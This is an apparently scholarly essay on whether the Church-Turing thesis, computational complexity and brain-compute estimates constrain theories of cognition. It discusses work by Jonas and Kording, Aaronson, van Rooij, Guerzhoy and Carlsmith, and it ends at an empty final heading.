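Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope*, accept that general-purpose programming languages can all compute the same functions. They deny that this makes the languages equivalent for cognitive science. In its usual form, a Turing machine receives all its input at the start and then works alone until it has an answer. Petters and Jung list seven features that this form leaves out:

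- interaction with the world;
- several processes at once;
- processes that continue indefinitely;
- operation in real time;
- richer input, for example from sensors;
- true randomness;
- the ability to examine one's own processing.

"The Church-Turing Thesis and the Brain" compares Turing-computability to the properties of bricks. One kind of brick may be as good as another for building a house, but this doesn't make all houses equivalent. The paper also contrasts ordinary life, in which our actions change what we see next, with a typical laboratory experiment, in which the next picture shown doesn't depend on what the participant just did.

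Petters and Jung are right that a function from a complete input to a final output is a poor description of an animal. But the features they list do not prevent simulation. The clerk who directed the baking by telephone received new readings as the cake cooked, and a Turing machine can likewise take new input at every step. Petters and Jung also accept too strong a version of the thesis, on which no mechanism can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. That is a claim about physics, and their main point does not depend on it, because cognitive scientists want to know how a system is organised and learn very little about that from the fact that a Turing machine could give the same answers.

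### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor for which a complete simulation already existed. The processor powered early home computers, and a nearly identical chip powered the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as if it were an animal with three behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then applied common neuroscience methods to see whether these would reveal how the chip works.

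Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does by seeing what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each of three games. For about 45 percent of the transistors, this made no difference. Disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, while 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none is specialised for a particular game, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these results that the chip has special Donkey Kong transistors.

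Other methods gave similarly misleading results:

- *Responses of single transistors.* A few transistors switched on more often for some brightnesses of the latest dot on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. None of the five that Jonas and Kording present was directly involved in setting the brightness.
- *Rhythms.* The average activity in different regions of the chip looked much like recordings from brains. But these rhythms were by-products of the chip's work and revealed little about how information moved through it.
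- *Influence between regions.* A statistical method that uses past activity to predict future activity found some real connections but missed others.

A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors at once did better, picking out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But it did not reveal the steps engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and may store the result.

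So even a perfect simulation and unlimited data did not explain how the chip worked. Jonas and Kording are careful about applying this to brains, which evolved, have many kinds of neurons, and do far more at once than the chip. They also tested the chip only while it was starting three games. They think they would have learned more if they had controlled the code, for instance by making the chip repeat a single operation, or if they had known that processors contain adders and looked for one.

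Good experiments on people already do something like this. Sternberg varied the length of the list while keeping almost everything else the same, and he had several possible algorithms in mind. The chip study is a good argument for such experiments, and it gives no reason to think brains can't be explained.

### Turing's wager

Researchers who cannot look inside a system have an even harder task. Some people argued that humans cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that they were confusing rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", with laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch a man he will squeak". People may have no complete rules of conduct and still obey laws of nature. Failing to find such laws would not show that there are none.

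To support this, Turing described a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the output for an untried number, and he doubted that even a thousand years would be enough.

An investigator who received one reply every two seconds for a thousand years would collect about 16 billion replies. There are 10¹⁶ possible sixteen-figure numbers, counting those that start with zeros, so the investigator would have tried about one in 630,000. Even if each of the program's 1,000 units of storage held only one binary digit, the storage would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible contents. A program can therefore follow exact rules and be computable even if nobody can work out the rules from what it does.

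In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) apply this reasoning to neuroscience. They acknowledge that neuroscientists can measure activity inside the brain and that computers can test thousands of candidate equations a second. But somebody still has to come up with the candidates, which is very hard for abilities such as understanding language. Even for Turing's small program, there might be more candidates than atoms in the observable universe. They recommend that neuroscientists focus on specific medical or technical uses, or on general principles that would narrow the search.

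This is a strong argument against expecting a complete mathematical description of the brain soon. But the number of candidates is a poor measure of how hard it is to discover something useful, because scientists do not test every candidate. Sternberg used 144 test trials from each of eight students to rule out several ways people might search their memory. Turing presumably wrote his program so that its replies would show no obvious pattern, whereas human behaviour has many patterns.

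### Can anyone obtain an adequate model of a brain?

*Toward a formal theory for computing machines* (2023) states that Turing machines can simulate every physical system whose defining equations are known. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody will ever know these equations for the brain, even if its dynamics are computable. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so no amount of computing power will help if nobody can obtain an adequate model.

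Their main reason is that human behaviour is not *ergodic*. In an ergodic process, averaging one case over a long time gives the same result as averaging many cases at one time. They illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of about 5 percent a round. Over many rounds, almost everyone loses nearly everything, while a few very lucky players keep the average high.

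Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data do not capture. A machine-learning system that performs well on examples like those it learned from may still perform badly when the situation changes. They respond similarly to people who cite the *universal approximation theorem*, which implies that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find the right network, and it assumes a fixed function, which they doubt exists for human behaviour.

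Landgrebe and Smith are right about what the theorem leaves open. But the gamble is a poor example for their conclusion, because it is not ergodic and yet has an exact model that fits in one sentence. They say that such a simple case does not generalise to real complex systems. If so, the difficulty must come from some feature of those systems other than non-ergodicity, such as the number of parts or the constant exchange with their surroundings. The lack of a guarantee also does not mean a system will fail. People too learn from a past that differs from their future, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that people often respond well to new situations.

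Landgrebe and Smith also discuss flaws in the tests that AI companies use to show progress. For example, OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. They admit that flawed tests don't show that machines lack general intelligence, but they predict that machines will be unable to cope with material absent from their training. Yet they also report that when a harder programming test came out in 2025, leading models scored roughly 23 percent on it, even though it used code that was not publicly available. This is some evidence against their prediction, although it does not show that anyone can model a brain.

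Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that nobody will obtain a complete model of a particular person's brain, but explaining a mental ability does not require one. Sternberg's account of memory search uses two numbers, about 38 milliseconds for each comparison and 397 for everything else, and leaves out nearly everything a brain simulation would include. If people do scan the list one digit at a time, his account explains why longer lists take longer to search.

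## How limits on time and memory constrain theories of cognition

On Sternberg's account, searching a list of six digits takes six comparisons. A theory that required 10⁴¹ comparisons would be just as consistent with the Church-Turing thesis, because an effective method can take any finite number of steps, but no brain could make that many comparisons.

In the 1980s, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave a well-known example of how long it can take to check whether beliefs are consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. One might expect a rational person to make this check, for instance by searching a truth table for a row in which every belief is true. With 138 independent statements, the table has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Even if a computer could check each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, it would need about 60 billion years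 to check them all, more than four times the age of the universe.

People have far more than 138 beliefs, so they cannot be using truth tables to keep them consistent. They might be using a better method, if one exists.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that its central question is how these requirements grow with the size of a problem, *n*. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the method children learn at school takes about *n*² steps. This is *polynomial* growth, which means that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of *n*. A truth table for *n* statements takes 2ⁿ steps, which is *exponential* growth. The table compares the two for a computer that takes a million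 steps a second.

| *n* | Time for *n*² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 0.0004 seconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 0.0025 seconds | 36 years |
| 100 | 0.01 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A faster computer hardly helps when the number of steps grows exponentially. One that is a thousand times faster could handle only ten more statements in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. If the algorithm took *n*² steps instead, the same computer could handle problems about 32 times as large.

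Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some polynomial algorithm solves it. Aaronson admits that this is crude, since an algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is useless even when *n* is 2. He defends the definition because polynomial algorithms are usually fast in practice and exponential ones slow. The definition also doesn't depend on details such as whether a Turing machine has one tape or two.

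### NP-hard problems

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes someone who must house 400 philosophers at a conference. There is room for only 100 of them, and certain pairs refuse to stay in the same building. Checking whether a proposed list of 100 works is easy, because it contains only 4,950 pairs, but finding such a list may be much harder. The number of possible lists rises from 15,504 for 20 philosophers and 5 places to about 2 × 10⁹⁶ for 400 philosophers and 100 places.

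P is the class of problems that a polynomial algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial algorithm can check a proposed solution, such as a list of guests. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. The housing problem is NP-complete, and so is Cherniak's problem of checking beliefs for consistency. Someone given the right row of the truth table can quickly confirm that every belief is true in it, but no known polynomial algorithm always finds such a row when one exists.

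Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists. A proof would show that P and NP are different, as almost all complexity theorists assume. A computer can determine whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols by trying every string up to that length, but there are at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Gödel pointed out that if a much faster method existed, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, even though the Entscheidungsproblem has no solution.

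Aaronson sees excellent reasons to doubt that human brains can solve problems that are intractable for computers. Most people can work out that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but few could quickly find the two factors given only 1,591. Anyone who could solve NP-complete problems efficiently could also factor enormous numbers, and people are worse at factoring than computers. People may still be better at some special cases of NP-complete problems. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons do not fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon in each, yet many standard algorithms take exponentially many steps to establish this when it is written as a logical formula. This is a reason to look for a better algorithm, but it gives no reason to think that people solve the problem without using an algorithm.

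### A lookup table for conversation

Turing proposed testing machines by conversation. A program passes the *Turing test* if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it cannot reliably tell it from a person. Aaronson points out that some program could pass, because a finite table could list a suitable reply at every point in every possible conversation of limited length.

The table would be far too large to build. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of 1,000 characters, or about 2 × 10¹⁴³¹, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a table for conversations of ten characters would have about 2 × 10¹⁴ entries, twice Aaronson's rough figure for the number of connections between neurons in a brain. Most of the entries would be gibberish, but even if only two characters made sense at each point, there would still be about 10³⁰¹ conversations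 of 1,000 characters.

Aaronson uses the lookup table to argue that anyone who thinks no computer could pass the Turing test has to appeal to limits on time and memory. Penrose, for example, could have claimed that every program able to converse like a person needs time or memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If so, no computer in the universe could simulate a brain, even though a Turing machine could. In 2011, Aaronson found no compelling evidence for this claim and saw little hope of proving it, since nobody can even prove that P and NP are different. Language models now hold long, fluent conversations on ordinary computer hardware, which is good evidence against the claim.

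The table also matters for Searle's argument about the person who answers questions in Chinese by following a program without understanding them. Some critics reply that Searle encourages us to imagine something as simple as a giant lookup table, whereas a program small enough to exist would need ways of representing abstract concepts, learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but does not commit to it, because it implies that a table and a compact program could behave identically while only the program had a mind. The critics are right that a compact program must exploit patterns in language and the world, since it has no room for a separate answer to every conversation. But counting table entries does not settle whether exploiting those patterns amounts to understanding.

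### The extended Church-Turing thesis

NP-hardness results concern Turing machines and equivalent computers. They apply to brains only if neurons cannot work on some fundamentally faster principle. The extended Church-Turing thesis, that no machine is more than polynomially faster than a Turing machine, would rule out such a principle. A polynomial slowdown might turn a million steps into a trillion, which may be far too slow for practical use, but it cannot turn a polynomial number of steps into an exponential one.

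Quantum computers are the main challenge to the extended thesis. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described a quantum algorithm that factors whole numbers in polynomial time. The best algorithm that Aaronson cites for ordinary computers takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of *n* steps for a number with *n* digits, which grows faster than any polynomial. If no fast ordinary algorithm for factoring exists, and engineers can build large quantum computers, the extended thesis is false, but the original thesis could still be true because it is not about speed.

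Even a quantum computer would probably not make NP-complete problems tractable. The best general method, which Lov Grover discovered in 1996, searches 2ⁿ possibilities in about 2 to the power of *n*/2 steps. For Cherniak's 138 statements, that is about 6 × 10²⁰ steps instead of 3.5 × 10⁴¹. At a billion steps a second, the search would take about 19,000 years instead of 10²⁵, which is still far too long for a person checking their beliefs.

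Theories of the brain only need the extended thesis to hold for machines that do not use quantum computation. Brains are unlikely to use it, given estimates of how quickly superpositions disappear in warm, wet tissue. If they did, some problems that now look too hard for a brain, such as factoring large numbers, could be tractable, but people show no sign of this ability.

### The tractable cognition thesis

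*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) defines the *tractable cognition thesis* as the requirement that computational models of mental abilities be tractable, on some reasonable definition of "tractable". If a theory implies that people solve an intractable problem, something is wrong with the theory. Between 1986 and 2001, Cherniak, Hector Levesque, John Tsotsos and Marcello Frixione all defended a version in which "tractable" means solvable in polynomial time.

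Iris van Rooij's *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) argues that this version may be too strict because it could exclude true theories. A problem can be NP-hard in general but easy to solve when one of its features is small. Van Rooij therefore proposes that mental abilities be *fixed-parameter tractable*, meaning that the number of steps may grow exponentially with some feature *k* of the problem, but only polynomially with its overall size *n*. If *k* is always small in the situations people face, the exponential part stays small too.

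An example in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through *n* cities. Imagine stretching a rubber band around all the cities on a map. The shortest trip visits the cities that touch the band in order, because a route that crosses itself can always be made shorter. The only difficulty is where to fit in the *k* cities inside the band, and one algorithm does this in roughly 2ᵏ × *k*² × *n* steps. With 50 cities, 5 of them inside, that is

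2⁵ × 5² × 50 = 40,000 steps.

Trying every round trip through the 50 cities would mean checking about 3 × 10⁶² routes. Doubling the number of cities to 100 only doubles the algorithm's steps, to 80,000, if 5 are still inside. But if 50 of the 100 were inside, the algorithm would need nearly 3 × 10²⁰ steps.

*Theory Before the Test* shows how one can use tractability to improve a psychological theory. Suppose that an animal can always find a route around several feeding sites on which it gains more food than the journey costs. This is intractable in general, since there are 120 possible orders for 5 sites but about 1.3 trillion for 15. One way to repair the theory is to assume that the animal never considers more than 5 sites. Another is to assume that every site has plenty of food. If the most expensive trip between two places costs *c*, and each of *n* sites provides at least *c* + *c*/*n*,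 the total is at least

*n* × (*c* + *c*/*n*) = (*n* + 1) × *c*.

A round trip from home through *n* sites has *n* + 1 stages, and no stage costs more than *c*, so the food covers the cost whatever order the animal visits the sites in, and it doesn't have to search for one that works. If the first repair is right, the animal should start to fail when there are more than five sites, whereas under the second it should start to fail when food becomes scarce. An experimenter could test both predictions.

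The experimental evidence is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews work on how people learn categories, understand sentences and reason about one another. In several cases the polynomial version of the thesis fails but the fixed-parameter version succeeds. In one case of social reasoning, though, the tasks that people found harder were not the ones with higher computational complexity. This shows that complexity is not a direct measure of mental effort, but it does not refute the thesis, which is only about what people cannot do.

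### Why approximation does not rescue Bayesian theories

Many psychologists describe perception and reasoning as *Bayesian inference*, which means working out how probable each explanation is, given the evidence. Someone who hears a crash in the kitchen might suspect the cat, an open window and a badly stacked shelf. Each may or may not have played a part, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations. With 40 possible causes, there are about 1.1 trillion.

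Exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, and one can see why by turning Cherniak's problem into a question about probabilities:

1. Toss a fair coin for each simple statement, and count the statement as true if the coin lands heads.
2. Connect the coins to an alarm that rings only if every belief comes out true.
3. The probability that the alarm rings is the share of truth-table rows in which all the beliefs are true. With three statements and two such rows, it is 2/8, or 1/4.
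4. If the beliefs are inconsistent, the probability is 0. Otherwise it is more than 0.

Any method that can calculate such probabilities for every arrangement of causes can therefore also check any set of beliefs for consistency.

Defenders of Bayesian theories often reply that the brain only approximates the right probabilities. But finding an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two is also NP-hard, because such an estimate would still distinguish 0 from every positive number. It is easier to estimate the probability that the alarm will ring to within a percentage point, which usually takes only 10,000 simulated rounds of coin tosses. In perception, however, the alarm has already rung, and the brain must infer what caused it. If only one combination of tosses in a trillion sets off the alarm, the simulation will need about a trillion rounds to produce a single relevant example.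 Any exact pattern of light on the retina is similarly improbable beforehand.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij made the general point to cognitive scientists in 2011 in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij contrast these results with how quickly and easily people typically draw the inferences in question. The contrast shows that a Bayesian theory must restrict the problems it assumes people solve, not that the brain isn't Bayesian.

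Restricting how events depend on one another can greatly reduce the computation needed to find their probabilities. Suppose 40 yes-or-no events form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. To find the probability of the last event, one can work along the chain and keep only two numbers at each stage, the probabilities that the current event does and does not happen. Each of the 39 links takes four multiplications, for a total of 156, while going through every combination would again mean considering 1.1 trillion. The amount of computation here depends on how densely the events are connected. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) studies which features of this kind make approximation tractable.

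### Rare worst cases and rules of thumb

A common objection to the tractable cognition thesis is that NP-hardness describes worst cases, which people may rarely meet. If every belief has the form "A or B", where A and B are simple statements, a polynomial-time algorithm can check any number of beliefs for consistency. Computers also solve many large examples of NP-complete problems in practice. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that artificial intelligence and other advances already provide most of the benefits that would follow if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. People deliberately design such codes to be hard to break, and everyday life may contain few problems that are hard in this way.

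This is a good objection to anyone who rejects a theory merely because some imaginable case is intractable. But a theory that relies on easy cases should specify what makes them easy, as the repaired theories of the foraging animal do. Otherwise, no one can test whether people face only easy cases, or predict when people will fail.

Others object that brains use *heuristics*, quick rules of thumb that usually work. For example, an animal could always go to the nearest site it has not yet visited. With 15 sites, it would consider only 15 + 14 + … + 1 = 120 distances. This is tractable, and animals may well do something like it. But the rule sometimes misses a route that would have worked, so if animals follow it, the theory that they find such a route whenever one exists is false.

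Heuristics may also fail to come close to the right answer. *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?* discusses theories on which the brain repeatedly adjusts its explanation of what it senses, each time making it more probable. This might work well for simple forms of perception. But when many causes interact, as they do in working out another person's intentions, the process can stop at an explanation that is better than any similar one but arbitrarily far from the best.

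A more cautious defence is that people only behave *as if* they did the ideal calculation, a view that van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2018) examine. This removes the need to find the calculation in the brain, but always producing the same answers would still be intractable. A fast heuristic that did so would itself be a fast algorithm for a problem that has none. The heuristic must therefore sometimes give a different answer, and those cases are evidence about what people actually do.

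### A hundred steps in half a second

A polynomial algorithm can still be too slow. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025) distinguishes the requirement that processing time not grow explosively with the size of the problem from the requirement that processing finish in time for the task. If people recognised a word by comparing it with each word they know in turn, at Sternberg's rate of 38 milliseconds per comparison, the time would grow only in proportion to their vocabulary, more slowly than with many polynomial algorithms. But someone who knew 10,000 words could need more than six minutes to recognise one.

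In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard turned the speed of neurons into a limit on theories. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people can recognise a picture or a word and react to it in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds a step, that leaves time for

500 / 5 = 100 steps, one after another.

A computer program for the same task might take millions of consecutive steps. If so, it cannot be what the brain does, even if it always gives the right answer.

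The limit applies only to steps that must happen one after another. Neurons can work at the same time, which can make the sequence much shorter. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 additions. Many adders working side by side can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. Feldman and Ballard's argument therefore favoured theories in which many simple units work together.

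But working in parallel does not overcome exponential growth. Suppose, generously, that each of 10¹¹ neurons could check one row of a truth table at every step. In 100 steps they would check 10¹³ rows, enough for 43 statements. In a hundred years they would check about 6 × 10²² rows, enough for 75 of the 138 statements in Cherniak's example.

The figure of 100 is only rough, because a single neuron may do something more complicated than an adder does, and some neurons are faster than others. The limit is most useful for studying fast abilities. Each of Sternberg's comparisons, for instance, leaves time for only seven or eight steps, so an explanation of how the brain makes the comparison can use no more than that. The limit does not apply to slow, deliberate thought, such as long division, in which a person can take thousands of steps and write down the results.

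### A claimed proof that learning human-like cognition is intractable

Complexity theory also applies to the process of building a mind. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that cognition is computation, but claim to prove that creating human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The data come from a distribution *D*, which determines how often each situation and behaviour occur together. Ingenia must find a program, within a size limit, that responds to new situations as a person might. The standard is very low, because the program only has to do better than random choice by a margin that does not shrink too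 fast as situations become more complex, such as 1/*n*², where *n* is the length of the description of a situation. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in a situation, a random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, so for *n* = 100 a success rate of 1.01 percent would be enough. The method also does not have to find such a program every time.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of example strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1. The task is to determine whether some small, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing, given a promise that one of the two is true. One difficulty is that the labels might come from a cipher with a secret key. A program that contains the key could predict every label, but the labels would look random to anyone without it. Shuichi Hirahara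 proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, given standard assumptions in complexity theory.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a tractable learning method.
2. Give the method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat the whole process enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
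4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, which is impossible on the standard assumptions. So Ingenia has no such method.

They conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy" that does not come close to human behaviour, and that cognitive scientists who treat such systems as models of the mind will misunderstand the mind. They extend this conclusion to abilities such as language and perception. They do not reject computationalism. They recommend using ideas from computer science, such as tractability, to develop theories of cognition without trying to build minds.

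In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to step 2. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof requires it to learn from any distribution that an efficient program can generate. A method could fail with ciphers and still learn from human data, because human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players mostly make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce sentences.

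To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the same reasoning would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The reasoning would even apply to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial.

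The objection seems decisive. The theorem shows that no efficient method can learn everything an efficient program can generate, a result computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s. It does not show that human behaviour is among the things no efficient method can learn. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular set of beliefs hard to check because checking beliefs is NP-complete in general.

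One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts, because people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and usually need pencil and paper to do this. If the data include what they write down, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could predict the result, but this would not be an interesting limit on artificial intelligence.

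Guerzhoy also emphasises that learning systems start with assumptions. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a structure suited to images, and a different structure might suit human behaviour. Children, for example, learn to behave like people from imperfect data, presumably because a human brain is already suited to learning what people do. This does not prove that engineers can find a suitable structure, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

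The objection has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds the evolutionary argument that if no physical process could tractably produce creatures with human language, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a reasonable reply to the broad claim that creating human-like minds is intractable, but it is less relevant to the theorem, because evolution did not involve learning from examples of human behaviour.

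The performance of language models is harder to reconcile with van Rooij and colleagues' conclusions. Their standard requires only slightly more success than chance. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible replies of 100 characters, and if 10³⁰ of them were sensible, a random reply would be sensible about once in 10¹¹³ attempts. Language models give sensible replies to most ordinary questions. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, and that trivially simple situations may be manageable. But people also deal only with situations of limited size, and language models already handle questions many pages long.

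Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems can seem impressively human, but say that more rigorous tests expose the differences. Those differences, and the fact that different algorithms can give the same answers, are good reasons not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, and neither depends on the theorem.

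## Estimates of the computing power needed to match or simulate a brain

The Church-Turing thesis sets no limit on how long a calculation may take, so it does not determine how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does. Suppose a program could do it with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. A clerk who did one operation per second would get the same results, but would need about 32 million years to work through one second of the program.

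Estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain have to be based on facts about brains. They are usually given in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One such operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. The standard reference is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

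These figures assume the right software, enough memory and fast enough connections inside the computer. They are also not minimum requirements. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to build a bridge across the river, but a better design might use fewer.

### Counting synapses and spikes

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which affect other neurons at junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's main estimate multiplies three numbers:

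1. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. On average, each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
3. Each arrival takes 1 to 100 operations to model, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, which would raise the top of the range to 10¹⁹. Carlsmith prefers the lower rate because spikes take a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that even 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

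The number of operations per spike is harder to defend. One operation is enough if a spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. In a real synapse the effect rises and fades, and Rahul Sarpeshkar, who designs brain-like electronics, allowed 40 operations for a response lasting 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers this. His best guess is that learning, which changes the strengths of synapses, also takes between 1 and 100 operations per spike, so the total stays within the range.

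The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Some simulations instead update every synapse a thousand times a second, which takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one operation per update. That is at least a thousand times as much as one operation per spike, and the difference comes entirely from how the program is written.

### Scaling up from the retina

Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10⁹ calculations a second. He multiplied by about 100,000 to cover the rest of the brain, which gave 10¹⁴. This method is attractive because it seems to avoid the question of which biological details matter, since the computer only has to do the same job.

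The retina suits the method because researchers know roughly what it does. About 100 million cells detect light, and about a million nerve fibres carry the processed signals to the rest of the brain. But Moravec's starting figure depends on how closely the computer has to match those signals. Carlsmith reports that some newer neural-network models, including two of retinal cells, use 10⁷ FLOP/s or more per cell. At that rate, a million output cells would need at least 10¹³ FLOP/s, and applying Moravec's multiplier would give at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

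The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain, because its signals flow almost entirely in one direction. The estimate could instead compare the visual cortex with programs that recognise objects in images, but what the visual cortex does is less clear. Carlsmith gives both versions less weight than the synapse count, and treats the visual cortex version as weak evidence that his main range is not far too low.

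He also mentions, but did not check, an estimate by the research group AI Impacts based on communication within the brain. The group estimated that the brain passes between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ messages a second along its connections. The few computers it compared passed about 1.7 such messages for every 1,000 floating-point operations. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform roughly 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no obvious reason to expect the same ratio in brains, since engineers chose the balance between calculation and communication in those computers.

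### The limit from energy

A brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much information it can erase with that. By *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the limit is as follows:

1. *kT* = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 ≈ 4.28 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
2. Multiplying by ln 2, about 0.693, gives 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.
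3. Twenty watts is 20 joules a second, and 20 / (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Anders Sandberg published a higher limit of 1.6 × 10²² operations a second in 2016. He took the minimum energy to be 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than half of what the formula gives at body temperature.

The limit applies to erased bits, and a floating-point operation normally erases many. If each operation erased ten bits, the limit would be about 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Real neurons seem to operate far below this limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy. If that were true of the whole brain, it would process only about 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits a second.

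Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain's performance takes more computing power than the limit allows, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. One gap is that Landauer's principle doesn't apply to a process that erases no information. More importantly, the limit applies to the brain's own information processing, not to a simulation of its physics. A stone uses no power, yet simulating every molecule in it would take an enormous amount of computing.

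### Estimates since 2020

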